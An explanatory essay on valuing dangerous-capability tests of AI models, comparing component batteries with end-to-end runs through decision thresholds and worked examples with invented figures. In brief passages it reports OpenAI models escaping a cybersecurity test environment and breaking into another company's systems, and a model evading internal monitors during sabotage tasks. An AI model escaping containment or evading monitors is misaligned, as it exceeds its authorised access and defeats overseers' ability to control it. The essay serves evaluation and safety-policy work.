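# Choosing between end-to-end and component tests of dangerous AI capabilities: a value-of-information approach

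## Two ways to test for a dangerous capability, and what makes a test worth running

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, or help a person to cause it, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these tests on new models before release. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises test designers to start with that decision, then identify the harm in question, the skills the harm would need, and the level of skill that would be worrying. It also points out that a test can fail in both directions. If it misses a real danger, the developer may release something harmful. If it is too strict, the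 public loses a useful model, and people may have stopped trusting the test by the time a real danger turns up.

### Component batteries and end-to-end runs

Harmful acts of this sort usually take many steps, and a tester can test for the capability in two ways. A *component battery* is a set of tests, each measuring one skill or step the act requires. In an *end-to-end run*, the model, or a person using it, attempts the whole chain of steps in a safe stand-in for the act.

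In biology, a typical component battery consists of written questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, lists four such question sets. One contains 322 virology problems, each followed by four to ten statements, and the model gets credit for a problem only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. For another, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves and added realistic mistakes for the model to find and correct. OpenAI chose troubleshooting because it suspects that hands-on laboratory knowledge is one of the main things a would-be weapon maker lacks.

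For an end-to-end test of the same danger, researchers recruit novices, give some of them an AI model and others only the internet, and count how many complete a harmless laboratory workflow. The two designs can produce different results. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is better evidence that results can differ between designs than of what current models can do.

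In cybersecurity, a set of component tests might consist of a few dozen capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles where the solver must find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by breaking a cipher or taking a program apart, for example. For an end-to-end test, the tester builds a simulated company network, puts the model on one machine and gives it a goal several machines away, as the UK AI Security Institute does on its cyber ranges. The model then has to find weaknesses and gain access to one machine after another. Even a model that can solve every puzzle could fail this test by losing track of what it has learned along the way.

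How much of an attack counts as "the whole chain" depends on the harm in question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an expert-led test in which Astra attacked a hardened web browser. The model found previously unknown flaws and combined them, so opening a single file in the browser let it run commands on the computer itself. This is a complete browser compromise, but it would be only one difficult step in an attack on a hospital or a bank.

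### Why testers do not always run the whole chain

An end-to-end run is closer to the event people fear, but evaluators also test components, partly because some end-to-end runs are impossible to carry out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, gives ethics and cost as the reasons.

It would be unethical to make and release a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) extends this point to serious cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, and recommends proxy tasks, which resemble the harmful task but are acceptable to carry out. A proxy must predict performance on similar tasks to be useful. The paper suggests a modest bar, that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results it was not fitted to. This bar also matters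 for end-to-end runs that use a safe stand-in for the harmful task, because the stand-in is itself a proxy.

Other runs are too expensive to do often, or at all. A laboratory trial needs participants, supervisors, bench space and time, while a set of questions, once written, needs little more than computing power. The test itself can also be dangerous. CSIS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

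Google DeepMind usually tests a model on a suite of representative tasks and argues from low scores that the model lacks the capabilities a harmful act would need. This reasoning holds if the model fails at an essential step that its user could not manage either, because the harmful act then cannot be completed. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model that can do each step may still be unable to put the steps together.

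### Capability thresholds and OpenAI's procedure

A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a different release decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, create a known threat. It is Critical if, among other possibilities, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

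The wording of a threshold affects which test can show that a model has crossed it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Finding and exploiting flaws is a component skill, so strong results on component tests may be enough to show that a model is Critical. The High threshold in biology concerns what a novice can actually create, so evaluators have to infer much more from written questions.

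The precautions that follow when a model crosses a capability threshold use computing and disrupt work, and they are wasted if the finding of danger is mistaken. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet tighter security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it put the computing needed for its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work by people defending networks.

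OpenAI uses two classes of test to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. *Scalable evaluations* are automated and measure proxies for the capability. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score fixed in advance that signals the model may have reached the capability threshold. For the virology problems, OpenAI set it at 31%, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 55.78%. *Deep dives* are more expensive investigations that check the results of the scalable evaluations. They include attempts by human experts to get harmful help from the model, assessments by outside organisations, and "wet-lab" studies, in which people do real laboratory work. This division does not quite match the one between component tests and end-to-end runs. Consulting a virologist is a deep dive but not a run of any kind, and a simulated network attack is an end-to-end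 run that can be fully automated. In biology, though, a deep dive may well require an end-to-end run.

Every model that falls under the policy goes through the scalable evaluations before release. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which has three choices:

- It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommend the matching safeguards.
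- It can determine that the model has not, if the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, and recommend no further action.
- It can recommend a deep dive, if it needs more evidence before making up its mind.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. For the Critical level, the Safety Advisory Group may also order deep dives on models whose scores suggest they are "nearing" the threshold. The policy therefore links the more resource-intensive tests to models near the threshold, but it doesn't explain why those tests would be worth more there.

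Astra's biology results illustrate this choice. The model beat the indicative threshold on three of the four question sets. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, but it added that further wet-lab studies might change the conclusion.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is due for revision. OpenAI published the current version in April 2025. In a separate document on legal compliance, issued in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced that the framework would change, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing thresholds in September, and it appears not to have published a replacement by early December 2026.

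### What information is worth

The framework contains no rule for deciding when more evidence is worth gathering, but decision theorists worked one out in the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed how to calculate, before running an experiment, what it should be worth to someone who has to act on the result. Ronald Howard argued in "Information Value Theory" (1966) that probabilities alone cannot measure how much an uncertainty matters. A coin toss is equally uncertain whether the stake is a penny or a house, but only someone betting a house would pay much to know the outcome in advance.

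Their answer is that information is worth the loss it prevents by changing a choice. Without the test, the decision-maker would make a choice that has some average loss. Each result the test could give may lead to a different choice, with its own average loss. Weighting those losses by how likely each result is gives the average loss with the test. The *value of information* is how much lower this is than the average loss without the test.

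A very accurate test can therefore be worthless. If a developer will install the stronger safeguards whatever a laboratory trial shows, the trial saves nothing on this release. It might still help with the next model, but that saving should be counted toward that separate decision. Also, no test can be worth more than learning the truth for certain, which limits what anyone should pay for one. If certainty would save only a million dollars, a two-million-dollar trial costs more than it could save.

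### How a result changes a probability

A test result changes the choice only if it moves the decision-maker's estimate far enough. The *prior* is the probability they assign, before seeing the result, to the model having the capability, and the *posterior* is the probability they assign afterwards. The size of the change depends on how often the test errs. The test's *detection rate*, *s*, is how often it returns "capable" when the model is capable, and its *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is how often it returns "capable" when the model is not.

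Suppose 20 out of 200 models can carry out some harmful chain of steps, so the prior for any one model is 10%. Suppose also that an end-to-end run has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, while a component battery has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 40%.

| | End-to-end run | Component battery |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models flagged, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Other models flagged, out of 180 | 9 | 72 |
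| Posterior after "capable" | 16 of 25, or 64% | 19 of 91, or 21% |
| Posterior after "not capable" | 4 of 175, or 2.3% | 1 of 109, or 0.9% |

The battery misses almost no dangerous models, so a model it clears is very probably safe. But most of the models it flags are harmless, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones and the battery flags some of them by mistake. A model flagged by the end-to-end run is far more likely to be dangerous than one flagged by the battery.

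These posteriors hold only for this prior. If 100 of the 200 models were capable, the same battery would flag 95 of them along with 40 others, and a flagged model would have a 70% chance of being capable, up from 21%. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is the detection rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on how many of the tested models are capable as well as on the test.

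Testers can also trade one kind of error for the other. Astra correctly answered 63.33% of 60 questions on hands-on biological knowledge, well under the indicative threshold of 80%. But it had declined to answer many, and when OpenAI counted those refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a model that refuses may still know the answer. This makes the test less likely to miss a dangerous capability but more likely to raise a false alarm.

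### An invented example

Suppose a developer must choose between releasing a model with standard safeguards and releasing it with stronger ones, and can pay for either test before deciding. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and amounts of money are in millions of dollars. The error rates are the ones from the count of 200 models.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Harm *H*, if a capable model goes out with standard safeguards | 200 |
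| Cost *C* of stronger safeguards, which remove that harm | 20 |
| End-to-end run: detection rate *s* | 0.80 |
| End-to-end run: false-alarm rate *f* | 0.05 |
| End-to-end run: total cost | 6 (money 2, delay 3, hazard 1) |
| Component battery: detection rate *s* | 0.95 |
| Component battery: false-alarm rate *f* | 0.40 |
| Component battery: total cost | 0.5 |

*Hazard* here means the expected harm from running or reporting the test itself, such as an escape from a test environment.

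A value of 200 million dollars for *H* is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, because *H* is an average over everything that might follow the release of a capable model, including the likely case in which nobody manages to misuse it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a 200-billion-dollar disaster gives an expected harm of 200 million dollars. The assumption that stronger safeguards remove the harm completely goes beyond anything developers promise. OpenAI's standard for releasing a High or Critical model is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

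## Stating the decision and the probability at which it changes

To value a test, an analyst must first list what the developer could do, what might be true of the model, and how bad the outcome of each combination would be.

### The actions, the states and the losses

The developer in the invented example chooses between standard and stronger safeguards. OpenAI chose stronger safeguards when it released Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the added protections, including training against *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and automated monitoring whenever outside users have the model operate tools.

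A developer can also hold a model back. OpenAI did this later the same month with GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a company statement in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI was worried about the model acting without authorisation, not about a capability threshold, but a developer could do the same over a dangerous capability.

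Restricted access is an option between releasing a model and holding it back. In cybersecurity, it usually means letting defenders use a model before attackers can, as the AI company Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the choice as a game between a defender and an attacker. Early access for defenders beat public release in 95% of the simulations based on Mythos Preview, which varied slightly in their assumptions. In practice, there is no sharp line between restricted access and stronger safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's release because of hacking concerns, and two days later OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

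The model either has the dangerous capability or does not, so the four actions require eight loss figures. The figures for restricting access and for holding are newly invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Action | Model is capable | Model is not capable |
|---|---|---|
| Release with standard safeguards | 200 | 0 |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 20 | 20 |
| Restrict access | 30 | 30 |
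| Hold the release | 45 | 45 |

The loss of 20 covers engineering, computing and the legitimate work that stronger safeguards hinder. The losses of 30 and 45 are mostly benefits that people miss while they cannot use the model. Both of those actions lead to larger losses than stronger safeguards whether or not the model is capable, so a developer with these losses would never choose them and would decide between the original two.

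### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the model is capable. With standard safeguards, the developer loses *H* if the model is capable and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is *pH*. With stronger safeguards it loses *C* either way. The two actions are equally good when *pH* = *C*, which gives

*p\** = *C* / *H* = 20 / 200 = 0.10.

This probability is the *action threshold*. If the model has a 5% chance of being capable, the expected loss is 10 with standard safeguards and 20 with stronger ones, so the developer should keep the standard ones. At 30%, the expected loss with standard safeguards rises to 60, so the developer should switch to the stronger ones.

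The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described this break-even point in 1975, for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient and has no more tests to run. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, adds the option of testing first. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above an upper threshold, and test only if it is between the two. In an AI evaluation, the corresponding range is the *testing band*.

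Medical papers usually write the break-even formula differently. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H*, which corresponds to *C* here, is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Stronger safeguards save 180 if the model is capable and waste 20 if it is not, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 180/20) = 0.10, as before.

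Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same probability twice. Suppose doctors define a disease as having another blood clot and treat patients to prevent one. The chance of a clot then enters the calculation both as the probability of disease and as part of the loss. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it set *p* to the probability of a catastrophe instead of the probability that the model is capable. The figure of 200 already averages over the likely case in which nobody manages to misuse a capable model, so the developer would discount the harm twice and release too readily.

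### Why the threshold is usually low

Missing a dangerous model is generally far worse than taking a needless precaution, so *p\** usually lies well below one half. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states the rule in odds. If a missed danger is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*. In the running example, *L* is 180/20, or 9, so the threshold is odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. A regulator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a delay would have an action threshold of just under 1%.

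A threshold this low requires a lot of evidence. If that regulator starts from even odds, the test results must be 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. Kaur considers a test that counts harmful answers and assumes that an acceptable model gives half as many as an unsafe one. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful answers. If the rate is one in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097.

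People often find low thresholds hard to accept. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis. Calculations put the threshold at about a 2–3% chance of disease, but most doctors would not treat below 20–50%. In Rwanda, health professionals gave an average threshold of 52.5%, while a calculation from their own estimates of the harms gave 2.8%. Including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold only to 11.9%. One possible reason for the gap is that doctors mind a death from unnecessary treatment more than a death from untreated disease.

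A developer may feel the same reluctance to impose safeguards that might turn out to be unnecessary. But if it waits to impose them until a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it is acting as though *H* were at most 40, which is only twice the cost of the safeguards.

### A level of ability and a probability

The capability threshold and the action threshold are easy to confuse. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model counts as capable. The developer should act once the probability that a model meets it reaches the action threshold. If cheaper monitoring halved *C*, the action threshold would fall to 0.05, but OpenAI's definition of High would stay the same.

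A model can be close to the High capability threshold without being close to the probability at which the decision changes. If thorough testing shows that a model's ability is just short of High, the probability that it is High is close to zero, and another test would add little. A model that has had little testing might have a 10% chance of being High even if the best guess is that its ability is well below the threshold. OpenAI's framework allows deep dives on models that seem to be "nearing" a threshold in ability, but the value of a deep dive depends on the probability that the model is High. Models close to the capability threshold are often close to the probability threshold too, because evaluators tend to be least certain about them.

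The sharp line at High is a simplification. A model just below it could probably help an attacker almost as much as one just above it, yet the loss table assigns them losses of zero and 200 respectively. Where a small difference in ability barely changes the harm, finding out which side of the line a model falls on is worth less than the table implies.

Developers already act on probabilities well short of certainty. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI treated its earlier model GPT-5 as High in biology although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. OpenAI made the same choice for Astra. This is reasonable if the action threshold is low, but OpenAI has not published a threshold probability.

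Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss another kind of limit, set directly on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Such a limit can stay fixed whatever the precautions cost, whereas *p\** falls as they get cheaper.

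### Releases that cannot be undone

The losses also depend on whether the developer can reverse its decision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards when it discovers misuse, and it can still publish the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) later. Once it publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, so it cannot undo the release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight models.

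Suppose the value of 200 for *H* in the example assumes that the developer notices serious misuse within a few months and stops most of it. With public weights, the same misuse could continue for years. If that raised *H* to 800, *p\** would fall from 0.10 to 0.025.

Publishing the weights can also take away the option of stronger safeguards, since users can retrain the model to remove them. A few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of an open model after modifying it. They also want a lower capability threshold for counting open models as dangerous. A developer that adopts this threshold has to re-estimate *H*, because weaker models then count as capable and the average harm from a capable model is smaller.

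Open release can also help defenders, who can run and adapt the model on their own machines, and it adds little harm if attackers can already get an equally good model elsewhere. The *H* in the table should therefore be the extra harm from this release compared with not releasing the model.

Developers can preserve the option to stop a release by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners. It then widened access and let customers use the model through its servers, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still have stopped the release if it had received bad news.

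### Who bears the loss

So far *H* has been the harm to everyone. If the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, for example, its own *H* is 20. This equals *C*, so its *p\** is 1. Even if the developer knew for certain that the model was dangerous, it would only break even by strengthening the safeguards. No test result could give it a financial reason to act, so no test has any value to it.

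The public may value the same test highly. At a 30% chance of capability, the developer's expected loss is 6 with standard safeguards and 20 with stronger ones, so it prefers the standard ones. Society's expected losses are 60 and 20, which favors the stronger ones. A test could show which models need the extra protection, but the public benefits only if something makes the developer act on the result.

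This assumes that the developer bears all of *C*. In practice, some of it falls on users, including security staff whose legitimate requests the model refuses. If the developer bore a tenth of *C* as well as a tenth of *H*, its *p\** would return to 0.10. Its choice is distorted when it bears a smaller share of *H* than of *C*. Competition can increase the distortion, because a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival that does not. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker conditions for acting, the others come under pressure to match it.

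Liability law could make developers pay for more of the harm, and regulators could require them to act at the public's threshold. Koessler and colleagues favour limits based on harm to society, partly because such limits could align business conduct with public concerns, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes accept a delay without any such rule. OpenAI may care about the public, or it may expect to bear much more than a tenth of the harm from a serious incident.

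### When nobody can put a number on the harm

Many people will object that nobody can credibly estimate the harm from an AI-assisted catastrophe, and specialists largely agree. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and advise companies to let them inform decisions but not determine them. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

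*Break-even analysis* avoids part of this problem. The analyst works out how large *H* would have to be to change the decision, without estimating *H* precisely. If *C* is 20, raising *H* from 100 to 1,000 lowers *p\** from 0.20 to 0.02. If the model has a 30% chance of being capable, stronger safeguards are the better choice anywhere in that range, so people whose estimates of the harm differ tenfold can still agree on what to do. At 1%, standard safeguards are better throughout the range. The choice depends on the value of *H* only when the probability is between 2% and 20%.

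Anterola and colleagues encountered both situations when they estimated the extra harm from cyberattacks if a model as capable as Mythos Preview were open to the public. Their central estimate was about $68 billion a year. It depends on the total cost of cybercrime worldwide, which they took to be between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Public access exceeded their benchmark of $1 billion in extra harm across that whole range. Whether access limited to vetted users exceeded it depended on which part of the range they used. They also counted none of the benefit to defenders, and many of the other inputs were their own illustrative guesses, so the conclusion about public access is more reliable than the $68 billion estimate.

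A developer that declines to estimate *H* still acts on an implicit value. If it releases a model with standard safeguards when there is a 5% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, it is acting as though *H* were below 400. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people dispute it.

Still, break-even analysis does not settle the decision when the probability falls between 2% and 20%, where many of the difficult cases are likely to be. Someone also has to choose the range for *H*, and if they allow for a small chance of an almost unlimited disaster, the upper end can justify any precaution. The method also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $200 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $200 million. Anyone who would pay extra to avoid the disaster should use a larger *H*, but the method does not determine how much larger.

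Raman and colleagues would handle the uncertainty with a margin of safety and "good, not perfect" thresholds. In the example, that could mean acting at 2% instead of 10%. If *H* is really 200, a developer that strengthens safeguards for a model with a 5% chance of being capable spends 20 to prevent an expected loss of 10. The extra 10 may be sensible insurance against having badly underestimated the harm, but the developer should know that it is spending it.

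### Safeguards that leak

Real safeguards will not remove all the harm, although the first loss table assumes they do. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Suppose instead that stronger safeguards let through a quarter of the harm and restricted access lets through a tenth. If the model is capable, the loss is then 20 plus 50 with stronger safeguards and 30 plus 20 with restricted access.

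| Action | Model is capable | Model is not capable | Best choice when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with standard safeguards | 200 | 0 | below 13% |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 70 | 20 | 13% to 33% |
| Restrict access | 50 | 30 | 33% to 75% |
| Hold the release | 45 | 45 | above 75% |

Every action is now best for some range of probabilities, with three break-even points between the ranges. When the safeguards were perfect, a test that raised the developer's estimate from 20% to 60% would not have changed its decision, because both figures are above 10%. With imperfect safeguards, the same result would lead the developer to switch from stronger safeguards to restricted access.

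The first break-even point has risen from 10% to 13%, because the developer has less reason to add safeguards that prevent less harm. The formula is now *C* divided by the harm the safeguards actually prevent, or 20/150. The first two rows should be read with the lower ones, which correct the impression that worse safeguards justify more releases without them. If neither safeguards nor access limits prevented any harm, the developer would have to choose between a standard release and holding, and it should hold once *p* passed 45/200, or 22.5%.

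How much access attackers can be allowed depends on how much harm they could do with it. On the central estimates of Anterola and colleagues, attackers' effective access would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public release to get below their $1 billion benchmark. Limiting access to vetted users might achieve this, but only independent audits could confirm it, by measuring such things as how often impostors pass identity checks and how often attackers evade monitoring. For the most advanced models as of June 2026, Anterola and colleagues found that only restricting the model to the developer's internal use was clearly below the benchmark.

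## Estimating the probability of end-to-end capability from component results

To apply an action threshold of 10%, a developer needs to estimate the probability that the model can complete the whole task. Component results usually arrive first, so the estimate has to come from the model's scores on separate steps.

### Multiplying the steps

The simplest method is to multiply the success rates of the individual steps. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and any failure ends the attack. Its chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or about 19%. With a 99% success rate at each step, its chance is about 72%.

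Small errors in the step rates therefore change the end-to-end estimate a lot. A tester who tried a step only 20 times would usually see 19 or 20 successes whether the true rate was 95% or 99%.

A 19% chance of finishing also differs from a 19% chance that the model is capable. An attacker who could launch ten independent attacks with that model would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Evaluators first have to decide how often a model must finish to count as capable. If they choose one attempt in ten, a model that finishes 19% of the time is capable, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the 19% estimate is right.

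### Why the true figure can be higher

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the right answer if every step is necessary, the order is fixed, and the tester measures each step with the earlier ones already complete. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked this on ten multi-step tasks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each step. When they counted a run as a success only if the model got every intermediate answer right and in order, the multiplied estimate matched the real success rate, within statistical error, on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that reached the right final answer as a success, the estimate was too low on seven of the ten.

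The model had found routes that the testers had not listed. Højmark and colleagues deliberately picked tasks whose steps depend on one another, so the error is probably larger for something like a network attack, where there are many ways in and the attacker cares only about the final result.

Retries matter even more. If the model notices each failure and gets a second, independent try, its chance of completing a step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing all 32 rises from 19% to 92%. But second tries are often not independent, since a model that fails because it doesn't know a technique will probably fail again. On a real network, a clumsy first try may also alert the defenders. The AI Security Institute's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed try hurt the model's chances less than it would in a well-defended company.

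### Why the true figure can be lower

An average success rate can hide a bottleneck. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a mean pass rate does not show how success varies from task to task. A model could average 95% over 32 steps by always succeeding at 30 of them and succeeding at the other two only 20% of the time. It would finish 4% of its attempts, compared with 19% if it succeeded at every step 95% of the time. For any given average, the product of the step success rates is highest when they are all equal.

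Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. On the simulated 32-step network, it completed an average of 22 steps and finished all 32 in three of its ten attempts. A model that always got stuck at step 23 would have the same average but would never finish. On another simulated network, built to test attacks on industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the Institute learned little about its skill with the equipment.

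Testers can also misidentify the bottleneck. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 novices, which found no significant effect of AI on finishing the work. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments from a set and then join them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 finished, so poor hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method. Many of the others had requested the right fragments along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones.

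The correction changes what an evaluator should expect from a better model. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If a new model had given all of them correct advice, about 13 would have succeeded based on the original figures (60 × 12/56), and about 25 based on the corrected figures (60 × 12/29). The higher estimate may be too high, because people who chose badly might also have been worse at lab work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

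Some steps are not in the battery. If a chain has five untested steps that each succeed 80% of the time, a 72% chance of finishing the tested part becomes a 24% chance of finishing the whole chain. In a software example, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, passed the automatic tests on 38% of tasks. When reviewers read a sample of the work, none of it was fit to use without changes.

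The model must also decide what to do next at the hand-offs between steps. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from real laboratory records, each stopping just before the scientists made a decision. They asked AI agents to choose the next step and graded the answers against what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Questions in a component battery often contain such a hint, because they tell the model which problem to work on.

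### What a pass and a failure are worth

Luca Righetti, a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial, argues that failing tests like these is good evidence that a model is safe, while passing them is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. A model that cannot work out why a laboratory procedure failed probably cannot guide a novice through one. But even if the model can, the novice may not know what to ask, or may lack the practical skill to follow the advice. Evaluators respond to a pass by writing a harder test, and when models pass that too, the evidence of danger is still weak. Righetti worries that models will pass every available test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

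The component battery in the running example also gives stronger evidence against capability than for it. A "capable" result multiplies the odds of capability by 95/40, or about 2.4, while a "not capable" result divides them by 60/5, or 12.

Righetti's argument has limits for both failed and passed tests. Failure is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform at its best. A model may also fail a set of tests built around one fixed route when it would have found another, as experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest. Success is strong evidence when the threshold concerns a single skill, as part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity does.

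### When every leading model passes

In a post for METR (2026), Righetti writes that biology question sets can no longer clearly show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Developers used to help rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts. But by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological-risk evaluations of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three sets that companies used most were largely *saturated* (a test is saturated when the top models all score near the ceiling).

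The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the best model scored 43.8% and experts averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* later reported a score of about 54% for the OpenAI model it tested. Scores are still well below 100%, so the test can help rank new models. But the leading models passed the experts some time ago, so the test can no longer offer the reassurance of a below-expert score.

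As a battery saturates, its false-alarm rate rises. Suppose it flags 99% of capable models and 95% of models that lack the capability. A flag would then raise a prior of 10% to only 10.4%. A "not capable" result would still be informative, but fewer than one model in 20 would get one. Raising the pass mark helps only while models' scores still differ.

The estimate depends on things the questions don't test. Ho and Berg name two that sceptics stress, which are laboratory skills that people acquire only through practice and access to a suitable laboratory. They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule the danger out. Those judgements are consistent if the action threshold is low.

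### Novices working with a model on a computer

Some studies fall between a component battery and an end-to-end run. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), led by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave biology novices long problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Some novices could use only the internet, while others could also use several AI models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

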